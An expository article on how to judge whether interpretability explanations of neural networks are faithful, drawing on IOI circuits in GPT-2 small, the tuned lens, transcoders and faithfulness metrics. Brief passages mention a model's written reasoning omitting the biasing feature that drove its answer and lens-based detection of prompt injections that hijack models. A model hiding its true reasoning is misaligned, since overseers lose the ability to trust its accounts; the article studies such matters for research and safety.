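# Standards of evidence for claiming that an explanation is faithful to a neural network

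## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation of a neural network is faithful to the extent that it describes the computation the network performs. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure sets. Anyone who has the weights can calculate every step the network takes on a given input, but the arithmetic alone does not give an account that a person can follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this combination of complete formal knowledge and little understanding as the peculiarity of the subject. Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply such accounts by studying a network's internal parts, though a convincing account is much easier to produce than to check.

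### The parts of a language model

Researchers have developed most tests of faithfulness on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model should predict "Mary".

To make that prediction, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A list of these numbers is also called an activation. If one unit multiplies the inputs 3 and 1 by the weights 2 and −1 and adds the products, its activation is 5. Activations depend on the input, while the weights are fixed after training. The network computes its activations in successive stages, called layers. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still study because it is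 small, has 12 layers.

Later interpretability work has widely adopted the description of these layers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token's position has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads the list and adds its output to it. For example, if the list is (1, 0, 2) and a layer adds (0, 3, −1), the next layer reads (1, 3, 1). Information passes between positions only through attention heads, small units that read the residual stream at one token and write to the stream at another. In the sentence about the store, a head could read information at "Mary" and write it at the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all.

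The network uses the last state of the residual stream to compute a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score that is higher for more likely tokens. To get probabilities, the network raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "Mary" has a logit of 5 and "John" a logit of 3, the logit difference is 2 and "Mary" is *e*², or about 7.4, times as probable.

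To compare two predictions over the whole vocabulary, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a network's distribution *p* and an explanation's distribution *q* it is

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) log₂ [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)],

where the sum runs over all tokens *v* and the result is in bits. If the network is certain of "Mary" and the explanation gives "Mary" a probability of one half, the divergence is 1 bit; at one quarter it is 2 bits, and for identical predictions it is 0. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, provide a sense of scale. They averaged predictions over many texts and found that a small and a large model of the same family differed by 0.0068 bits. A crude method of reading predictions from the middle of another model missed that model's own average by 4 to 5 bits at most layers.

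### Indirect object identification

The sentence about the store is an example of indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in detail in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Each sentence names two people, repeats one of them as the giver, and stops just before the name of the receiver. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. For comparison, they also filled the templates with three different names, which keeps the grammar but leaves no right answer. The task is well suited to testing explanations because the answer is a single token and a short procedure solves it: find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the circuit for this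 task the most studied in any language model.

GPT-2 small does the task well. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found that it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only about 80% accuracy for the same network, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name ranks above every other token, not just above the wrong name. That is a harder test, and the mean probability of the right name in Wang and colleagues' data was only 49%.

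### Four things that go by the name of explanation

Researchers apply the word "explanation" to quite different objects, and a test that suits one of them may make no sense for another.

One kind of explanation is a simpler function that stands in for the network and makes its own predictions. It may be a short list of rules or a lens, which is a simple map from a mid-network activation to a prediction of the next token. For IOI, it could be the rule "choose the name that occurs once". On Wang and colleagues' sentences, this rule would agree with the network's preference 99.3% of the time, whatever mechanism produced that preference.

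Explaining a network with a high-level algorithm involves a bolder claim. The three-step procedure of finding names, dropping duplicates and reporting the remainder becomes an explanation of GPT-2 small when someone specifies which part of the network's state holds the result of each step. The explanation then implies that some activation represents "John is the repeated name" and that changing this activation should change the answer.

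A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out the task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect object identification (IOI). The list of heads identifies where the computation happens, but to understand it we also need an explanation of what each head does.

An explanation can also be a description in words. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces one that the language model GPT-5 wrote about the IOI circuit, which neatly divides the heads into those that copy names and those that suppress the wrong one. The description openly relies on published work, so its fluency isn't evidence that anyone examined the network to write it. A language model's written reasoning about its own answer is also this kind of explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) builds on earlier experiments in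 which such reasoning left out a biasing feature of the prompt that had demonstrably driven the answer.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, and most later discussion builds on this distinction. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can have either property without the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since it gives the judge unjustified confidence.

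In GPT-5's description of the IOI circuit, a group of heads identify the subject's name, John, and "actively suppress its logit at the final position". This seems to mean that the heads lower John's score directly. Wang and colleagues found that the effect is indirect. These heads steer the attention of other heads away from John, and those other heads then copy Mary. Both explanations predict "Mary", so a reader who hasn't seen the experiments has no reason to prefer one.

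Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was right would already understand the model. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. They imagine a system that claims to highlight the words in a text that led to the model's answer, but actually highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers accompanied by highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers. Nor can faithfulness be measured by comparing an explanation with what the model *ought* to have done, because a faithful explanation of a mistake has to describe the mistake. Oh and Jin (2026) extend the point to science in *Reliability,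 Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. A faithful explanation of an accurate model of a disease is still a finding about the model, and evidence about the disease has to come from elsewhere.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the thing it explains, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and object to the field's habit of declaring a method unfaithful after finding one counterexample. They would rather know for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is good enough to use. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) likewise treats faithfulness as relative to a set of inputs and to a tolerance that the user picks.

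The three-step IOI algorithm matches GPT-2 small's behavior on the original templates but not when one sentence is added. Wang and colleagues tested a text in which John and Mary go to the store, "Mary had a good day", and John then hands over a bottle of milk. Because both names now appear twice, the algorithm drops both and has nothing to output. GPT-2 small still preferred Mary about 77% of the time, and it preferred John 23% of the time, up from 0.7% on the ordinary sentences.

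### Why matching outputs is weak evidence

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two properties that are both called faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness when it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness, over a given set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts at each layer closely match the model's. Explanatory faithfulness is the property that matters for a claim about how a network works, but the definition is hard to apply as it stands because few explanations predict activations layer by layer. Gauderis and colleagues add that layers may be the wrong unit, since the same computation can often be spread over more or fewer layers.

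Two models can behave identically but reason differently. Jacovi and Goldberg noted, without endorsing it, that many tests in the literature assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since disproved this assumption by constructing two small networks, one with feedback loops and one a plain chain. When an experimenter reads their outputs after a fixed delay, the outputs follow exactly the same probabilities for every input, so no number of such readings can tell the networks apart. Recording a single internal unit separates them, at odds of 20 to 1, in about 17 trials.

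Trained networks differ in the same way. He and colleagues studied GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differ from one another only in the random starting point of training. All six solve IOI with an accuracy between 98.9% and 99.8%. They then looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer reliably enough to clear a fixed threshold. GPT-2 small needed three heads, as no pair of its 144 heads was enough, while in each of the other five models exactly one pair was. An explanation that named two heads would be right about those five models and wrong about GPT-2 small, and one could not tell this from their accuracy on the task.

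### Observing and intervening

Researchers can study the inside of a network either by observing it, which means recording its activations without changing them, or by intervening, which means changing an activation and seeing what effect this has.

Observation can establish that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. For example, a simple classifier trained on the residual stream at the last word of an IOI sentence might be able to tell which name occurred twice, even if the network makes no use of that information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collect such cases from both brains and machines in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it. Language models also encode grammatical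 properties that their task does not require.

Sometimes observation cannot determine, even in principle, which explanation is faithful. A study by He and colleagues showed this for networks with two unrecorded units. Recordings of the other units, however long, reveal only the product of the two hidden units' reliabilities, so reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 cannot be distinguished from 0.64 and 0.5. Setting one hidden unit by hand, once, is enough to tell the two cases apart.

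Intervening on a component can show that it matters without showing what it does, which Hu and colleagues describe as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. If disabling a head lowers the score for "Mary", the head matters, but it might copy Mary's name, suppress John's, or supply grammatical information that later heads need to do either. To distinguish these accounts, a researcher has to state in advance what each one predicts and choose an intervention for which the predictions differ. The size of an effect can also be misleading, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for a disabled head, by amounts that vary from input to input, so a weak effect does not show that the head was inactive.

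### Four tests and an ambiguous word

Common tests differ in how much of the network's internals they examine. Prediction agreement measures how closely an explanation's outputs match the network's on unaltered inputs. Causal basis alignment tests whether the internal directions (particular combinations of activations) that strongly influence an explanation's output also strongly influence the network's output, and in the same way. It is based on two requirements that Belrose and colleagues set out for lenses.

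An interchange intervention runs the network on one input while replacing part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps for which the network's output matches the proposed algorithm's prediction. In a comparison of methods on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Erik notes that IIA measures only whether final outputs match, so even a score of 100% does not prove that every intermediate step is right.

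Ablation replaces activations with an uninformative value to remove the information they carry. If a circuit is faithful, the network should still perform the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Completeness also requires the circuit to include everything the network uses for the task, which researchers test by damaging the circuit and the full network in the same way.

In the literature on circuits, "faithfulness" is also the name of one ablation score. Miller and colleagues give the usual formula, which is the logit difference after the ablation as a percentage of the intact network's. If the logits of two candidate names differ by 4 in the intact network and by 3 in the ablated one, the circuit scores 75%. The score describes outputs under one kind of ablation, so "75% faithful" does not mean that three quarters of the mechanism is known.

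How much faithfulness matters depends on what the explanation is used for. A safety case, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it, is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in the specific setting where its developers train or deploy it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. If a safety case cites an explanation of a model's internals as evidence, the people who decide on deployment are in the position of Jacovi and Goldberg's judge, but an error could affect far more people. They will often want assurance that some dangerous mechanism is absent. A circuit that accounts for most of a behaviour cannot provide this assurance, because the mechanism may lie in the part left out.

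## Stating a claim that can be tested

It is hard to say what result would disprove the claim "these heads do indirect object identification," a natural summary of the circuit of 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues proposed. If the heads fail on some sentence, a defender can reply that the sentence was not a fair example of the task. If other heads do the job as well, the defender can reply that the claim did not rule them out. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require a scientific explanation to come with a clear set of testable predictions. They also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that a researcher cannot easily adjust them to fit contrary evidence. As a warning, they cite two research teams that gave seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of how a network performs the same algorithmic task.

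### From a sentence to a claim

A testable version might read as follows. GPT-2 small will still give the receiver's name a higher logit than the giver's in at least 95% of sentences built from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates when an experimenter replaces the output of every head outside the 26 with its average over sentences that contain three different names. Researchers choose each part of this claim, and a different choice would change which evidence could count against it.

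The behaviour here is a preference between two names. If GPT-2 small ranks "the" above both names on some sentence, that counts against a claim that the heads make the network output the right name, but not against this one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to name the exact quantity they want to estimate (statisticians call it the estimand), because words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" stand for different quantities in different papers.

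Which failures count against a claim depends on the inputs the claim covers. If an explanation fails on text that puts "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the story, the failure doesn't refute a claim limited to the templates, because that text doesn't fit them. It would refute a claim about every sentence in which one person gives something to another.

Claims based on interventions need the same care. Joshi and colleagues describe an experiment that replaces the output of one head in the circuit, head 9.6, with its output on a sentence in which the two names are swapped. The network's answer then moves from one name towards the other. This result supports the claim that intervening on head 9.6 changes the answer under the tested conditions, but not the claim that head 9.6 is *the* mechanism, since other heads may have the same effect. A claim that the 26 heads are enough for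 the task is false if the network cannot do the task with only those heads intact, and a claim that they are necessary is false if the network can do it without them. Such claims should also specify what value replaces a deleted output, because results can depend on it.

So far the claim does not describe what any head does. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) sketched how to test the full explanation of the circuit in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, but did not carry out the test because the explanation leaves important details open. It does not specify how the network combines the outputs of several heads that do the same job, or whether the signal that steers the later heads away from the repeated name represents the name itself, its position, or both.

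These possibilities lead to different predictions. Suppose an experimenter records the signal on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and inserts it into "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". If the signal means "avoid the first name", the network should still answer "John". If it means "avoid John", the answer should switch to "Mary". *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) requires this kind of test for any claim about what a head means. A head may matter to the behaviour, carry decodable information and have a reversible ablation effect without having the role a researcher assigns to it.

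A claim about particular heads is also easier to refute than a claim about an algorithm. Hu and colleagues point to studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and across model sizes while the components running it changed. Such a change would refute "these heads do it" but not "the network drops the repeated name". They therefore treat the level of description itself as a hypothesis that researchers should test against the levels above and below it.

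The remaining choices are how much error to allow and whether the claim is about an average. If the 26 heads succeed on 93% of sentences, they pass a 90% threshold but fail a 95% one, so researchers have to set the threshold before the experiment. Averages can hide failures. If the logit difference is 4 on nine sentences and −2 on the tenth, the mean is 3.4 even though the network prefers the wrong name on the tenth. Testing a sample of sentences can refute a claim about every case by finding one counterexample, but it cannot establish the claim.

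Calculation from a network's weights can sometimes prove a claim about every possible input. Palumbo and colleagues studied a small network that takes logical formulas of 41 tokens. They showed that when the first attention head writes to the last position, each token's share of its attention is always between 2.09% and 2.85%, whatever the formula. Equal shares would be 2.44%, so the head can never concentrate on any one token.

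### Four tests for each part

Palumbo and colleagues express the claim that an explanation describes a network as four conditions, which they call axioms. They borrow the idea from program analysis, where researchers study a complicated program through a simpler approximation. They divide the network into a chain of parts, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, and the explanation into a chain of the same number of steps, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ. At each point, α translates activations into the explanation's terms, such as "John is the repeated name", and γ translates those terms back into activations.

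| Axiom | What the experimenter does at part *i* | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Runs the explanation from the input through step *i* | The network's translated state after part *i* |
| Component equivalence | Gives step *i* the network's own translated state from just before part *i* | The network's translated state after part *i* |
| Prefix replaceability | Runs the explanation through step *i*, writes the result into the network and lets the network finish | The network's normal output |
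| Component replaceability | Replaces only part *i* with step *i* and lets the network finish | The network's normal output |

Each match has to occur with a probability of at least 1 − ε on inputs from a stated distribution, where ε is the error allowed. For prefix equivalence, this means

Pr[α*ᵢ*(*tᵢ*(…*t*₁(*x*))) = *hᵢ*(…*h*₁(α₀(*x*)))] ≥ 1 − ε for every part *i*.

Checking each step separately is not enough, because errors can build up. If every step is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, the first ten steps together could be wrong on up to 10%, and a hundred steps could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues showed this by deliberately damaging the first step of one of their own explanations. The later steps' scores on the component tests did not change, but the prefix error at the final output rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

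### Boolean satisfiability

That explanation concerned a network for a logic problem called 2-SAT, which is to decide whether a formula such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)" is satisfiable. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for each variable makes the whole formula true. Palumbo and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer on random formulas with ten clauses like "(A or B)" and up to five variables. It classified 99.76% of new formulas correctly.

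The explanation has three steps. The first layer sorts the text into clauses. In the second layer, 34 units check the formula against the 32 possible combinations of true and false. The network then answers "satisfiable" if any unit is active. The middle step has two versions. In the simple one, a unit becomes active if the formula is true under any combination on that unit's list. The detailed one uses small decision trees, which also account for combinations that keep a unit inactive.

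| Test | Error, simple version | Error, detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses match after the first step | under 0.004% | under 0.004% |
| Output survives replacing the first layer | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All 34 units match after the second step | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Output survives replacing everything through the second step | 0.29% | 1.28% |

These figures are upper limits of 95% confidence intervals. The simple version predicts which units are active much less well, but it preserves the output better. Someone who compared only outputs would therefore have chosen the explanation that fits the network's internals less well.

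The low output errors also depend partly on the translators. When reading from the network, Palumbo and colleagues counted a unit as active if its activation exceeded 0.5, but when writing to it they set active units to 2. Without this boost, the replacement changed the output on 24.9% of formulas for the detailed version and 13.5% for the simple one. They suggest that the network often adds up moderate signals from several units, whereas in the explanation one active unit is enough. The near-perfect score for clauses also depends on treating "A or B" and "B or A" as the same clause. This is reasonable because the second layer hardly distinguishes them, but if order counts, the error is 84.9%.

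### Modular addition

The second case is a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained and explained in 2023. It adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. According to their explanation, the network represents the inputs *a* and *b* as sines and cosines at five frequencies, and uses trigonometric identities to compute the sines and cosines of their sum. It then picks the answer *c* that maximizes the sum of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) over the five frequencies *k*. The correct remainder gives the largest sum because it makes every cosine equal to 1.

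Nanda and colleagues had tested the steps separately. Palumbo and colleagues added the prefix tests and found no mismatches, which puts the error below 0.034%. This result depends heavily on what counts as a match. The explanation's intermediate values are continuous numbers, which almost never exactly match values translated from a network, so for the second step Palumbo and colleagues treated two states as equal if they had identical effects on everything downstream. When they instead rounded the numbers to one decimal place, the error for that step was 100%.

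They acknowledge that their looser standard limits what the equivalence tests can show about the network's internal behaviour. A test that defines a match by later effects adds little to a test of outputs. The result is good evidence that the explanation captures what the rest of the network needs from the second step, but it gives little support to the claim that the network computes those particular sines and cosines accurately.

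Translators can also conceal differences between the explanation and the network. If a network stores 1/*x* but is explained as storing *x*, a translator that can compute reciprocals will make the two match perfectly. A translator restricted to linear functions will expose the error if the inputs vary enough. Anyone making a claim should therefore state what the translators are allowed to compute. Palumbo and colleagues regard their axioms as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

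### How close is close enough

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness also doesn't specify how close a match must be, only that an explanation's intermediate activations must "closely" match the network's. They accept that a network can be interpreted only at a given level of precision and with a given way of measuring it. The right level depends on the purpose. A rough account may be enough for steering a model, while a guarantee about its behaviour needs a finer one. In modular addition, the same explanation of the same step scored either no errors or all errors, depending on how the match was judged. Prefix equivalence is close to a usable form of the definition because it requires the researcher to specify the translators, the standard for a match and the error allowed.

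Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three tests for the claim that an activation represents something. Suppose a researcher claims that an activation represents "John is the repeated name". It must be possible to decode that fact from the activation, and removing the information must harm the network's performance. Inserting the information into a run on another sentence must also make the network more likely to treat John as the repeated name there. Failing any of these tests refutes the claim.

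Researchers disagree about whether a network's behaviour has one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that a trained network's internal computations contain an implicit explanation of its behaviour. They call the ideal account of these computations, which a faithful explanation has to match, the "ur-explanation", and they argue that it is unique. Joshi and colleagues hold that evidence can only narrow the candidates to an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart. Joshi and colleagues' view is the safer assumption for judging a published claim, because even if a unique explanation exists, a given set of experiments may not identify it.

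### Claims broader than their evidence

Hu and colleagues warn, using examples rather than a count of cases, that researchers may generalise mechanistic interpretations beyond the evidence. In one example, mice had to remember a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced a planning area on one side of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the animal had to move. The first experiment alone might have suggested that the activity did not depend on this area, although each side could restore the other. Researchers could make the same mistake with a network that has duplicate heads if they disable only one of them.

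Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often claims are worded more strongly than the evidence supports. They ranked claims on three levels: that two things go together, that changing one changes the other, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The top level also included claims that a mechanism is necessary or the only one. Of 185 claims in 50 papers, 53.5% were worded at a higher level than the method could support. In a typical case, researchers intervened on some components and then wrote that they had found "the circuit".

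That percentage is rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main assessments with human oversight, and when seven models repeated the work, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. Excusing purely conventional phrases lowers the main figure to 47%. The classification is also inconsistent about the common word "encodes", which is on the highest level in the assessors' instructions but on the lowest in the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to researchers. They say that the study measures how a reader could interpret the wording and is not evidence that the findings are unreliable.

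They propose that authors state which alternatives they have not ruled out and where the claim stops applying. For example, a claim might cover English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, but not other languages or larger models. *Position* (2026) audits ten papers, including Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification, and calls for authors to disclose the assumptions that let them draw a causal conclusion from their data.

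## Comparing predictions, and comparing what drives them

Once a claim specifies its inputs, its threshold and what counts as a match, the easiest test is prediction agreement. The experimenter can apply a rule such as "choose the name that occurs once" using only the text, or a lens using only a recorded activation, without changing anything inside the network.

### Scores for agreement

The simplest score is the share of inputs on which the explanation and the network give the same top answer. It ignores everything else about the probabilities. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. An explanation that gives "Mary" 99% and "John" 1% counts as a match, although its KL divergence from the network is about 2.3 bits. One that gives "Mary" 49% and "John" 51% counts as a failure, although its divergence is only about 0.001 bits.

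KL divergence gives the opposite result in both cases, so it is the better score for a lens. But researchers usually report its average over many texts, which can hide a rare failure.

Averaging the predictions before comparing them hides even more of their differences. Belrose and colleagues do this to measure a lens's bias, which is the KL divergence between the network's average prediction and the lens's. A lens that gave the network's average prediction for every text would have no bias, even though it ignored what the text said. A small bias therefore doesn't show that a lens is good, although a large one can reveal that it is bad.

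Researchers use a different score, loss recovered, for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a short list of active features, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise. To test one, an experimenter puts the rebuilt activation in place of the original and lets the network finish. The experimenter then looks at the network's loss, a penalty that is lower when the network gives the actual next token a higher probability. The score compares three losses:

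loss recovered = (*L*_deleted − *L*_rebuilt) / (*L*_deleted − *L*_intact).

If the loss is 3.0 in the intact network, 10.0 with the activation deleted and 3.35 with the rebuilt activation, the autoencoder recovers 95% of the loss. This percentage depends heavily on how the experimenter deletes the activation. Replacing it with zeros may raise the loss much more than replacing it with its average. If using the average gives a loss of only 4.0, the same autoencoder recovers 65%. A reader therefore needs all three losses, not just the percentage. Loss also measures how well the network predicts the text, not how closely its predictions match those of the intact network, so a reconstruction that worsens some predictions and improves others could still score 100%.

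### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The final state of the residual stream is the state *h* at some middle layer plus everything the later layers add. In 2020 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist proposed reading a prediction from *h* by leaving those additions out. This method, the logit lens, is

LogitLens(*h*) = LayerNorm[*h*] *W*ᵤ,

where LayerNorm is the network's own rescaling step and *W*ᵤ is the matrix it uses to turn the final state into logits. The logit lens requires no training. On GPT-2 its predictions move fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer.

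The logit lens works badly on some other language models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the last token the model had read. The logit lens is also the crude method that was off by 4 to 5 bits. They measured that bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B, even though they left the network's last layer in place. They argue that with such a bias, the lens's successive outputs can't be read as a belief that the network revises as it processes the text, because nobody should be able to predict which way a rational belief will move next.

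They trace the problem to two causes. The later layers may add something that isn't zero on average, and different layers may represent the same information along different directions. Their tuned lens corrects for both:

TunedLens(*h*) = LogitLens(*Ah* + *b*).

The list *b* supplies the missing average. If *h* is (1, 0, 2) and the later layers add (0, 3, −1) on average, *b* can add that amount to give (1, 3, 1). The matrix *A* translates the middle layer's directions into those of the final layer. Each layer has its own *A* and *b*, and training adjusts them to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the network's final predictions. Because the target is the network's output rather than the correct next token, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about text that the network hasn't learned. Training a full set of lenses took less than an hour on eight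 graphics processors. The tuned lens had a much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model family tested.

This improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lens was trained to optimise the same score. If an activation at layer 10 usually leads to the final answer "Mary", the lens can learn to output "Mary" at layer 10 even if the network doesn't compute the name until layer 20. The lens would then be predicting the network's usual final answer rather than showing what the network has computed by layer 10.

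A lens can also be useful without being faithful. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens's layer-by-layer predictions to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that try to hijack a model. This worked perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, but a standard method that measures how unusual an activation is, without using a lens, did equally well on those five.

### Agreement that fails on new inputs

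Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested how agreement changes when the inputs change. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to ten deep. The network had to predict each closing bracket, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. An attention head in the second layer finds that bracket. The head computes two short lists of numbers for each position, a query and a key, and each position attends most strongly to the positions whose keys match its query.

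Friedman and colleagues simplified these lists by keeping only the few directions along which they varied most in a sample of 1,000 training strings. With just four directions, the simplified network gave nearly the same predictions as the original on every bracket pattern seen in training. On new patterns, the original network was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. Someone who tested only familiar patterns would have concluded that those four directions captured what the head uses. The directions seem to have captured coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, but lost finer ones. Even with eight directions, the simplified network failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded.

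Another simplification was wrong in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the head put all its attention on the best-matching bracket instead of spreading some over the others. This version matched the original on new patterns, but on strings nested deeper than any in training, it did slightly better than the original's roughly 75% accuracy. A simplified model can therefore match the original on one kind of unfamiliar input but not on another, and it can make a network look either more or less capable than it is.

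They found a similar gap in four-layer networks trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one particular head reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the new languages. There was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java code, possibly because code that people write contains other clues to the right bracket. All of these networks were small, and the experiments simplified one head at a time, so the results don't show how large the gap would be in a current language model.

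These failures likely occur because the directions with the most variation are not always the ones that matter. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly when the experimenters kept only the two directions of greatest variation, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. If the test depends mostly on the easy feature, a simplified model that has lost the hard one will still score well.

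Testing on more varied inputs can't by itself show that an explanation is faithful, since two different mechanisms may produce the same outputs on all of them. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which put a list in the same order by different steps. Olah is concerned with transcoders, which learn to reproduce what a component of the network does using a small number of active features. Researchers then trace circuits through the transcoder instead of the component. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders do at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and ease of interpretation, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

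*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a toy network with a known logical algorithm and a transcoder that spans several layers. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones. It is as though the network first computed "A and B" and then combined the result with C, while the transcoder detected all three at once. Intervening on the intermediate result would reveal the difference, but comparing outputs would not. Agreement scores for descriptions in words have the same weakness, which also allows rival circuits to score equally well.

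### Testing what drives the lens

Causal basis alignment compares the directions that most influence a lens's output with those that most influence the network's output. Belrose and colleagues erase a direction *v* from an activation by replacing the amount of *v* it contains with the average amount over many texts. For example, the activation (1, 3, 1) contains 3 units of the direction (0, 1, 0). If the average is 2, erasing the direction gives (1, 2, 1).

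The influence of *v* on a function *f*, such as a lens, is the average KL divergence between the function's predictions before and after the erasure:

σ(*v*; *f*) = E[D(*f*(*h*) ‖ *f*(*h* with *v* erased))].

The test then has five steps.

1. Find the direction with the greatest influence on the lens.
2. Find the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and continue in this way. Belrose and colleagues call this search causal basis extraction.
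3. Erase each direction from the network's own activation at the same layer, let the later layers run, and measure how far the network's final prediction moves.
4. Rank the directions by their effect on the lens and by their effect on the network, and calculate how well the two rankings agree.
5. Check whether a change to these directions moves both outputs the same way.

Step 4 used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, the correlation was 0.89. The plot of individual directions was more informative, because it showed no direction that strongly affected the lens but hardly affected the network. A lens that relied on coincidental patterns in the activations would probably produce some such directions.

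An invented example with three directions shows what the correlation leaves out.

| Direction | Effect on the lens | Rank | Effect on the network | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 bits | 1 | 0.45 bits | 1 |
| B | 0.20 bits | 2 | 0.02 bits | 3 |
| C | 0.05 bits | 3 | 0.30 bits | 2 |

The correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of directions and *d* is the difference between a direction's two ranks. Here it is 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8), or 0.5. Three of the six possible orderings of three directions give at least 0.5, so the figure alone is no evidence of faithfulness. The individual effects are more useful because they show that the lens depends on B, which the network barely uses, and makes little use of C, which the network relies on.

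Rankings also leave out the size of the effects. If erasing A, B and C moved the network's prediction by 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001 bits, the correlation would be 1, even though the network would hardly depend on any of them. A report of this test should therefore include the effect of each direction as well as the correlation.

### Checking that both outputs move the same way

Erasing a direction may make "Mary" more likely in the lens's prediction and less likely in the network's, yet produce KL divergences of the same size. Belrose and colleagues therefore measure stimulus-response alignment, which compares the change in the lens's prediction after an intervention (the stimulus) with the change in the network's prediction (the response).

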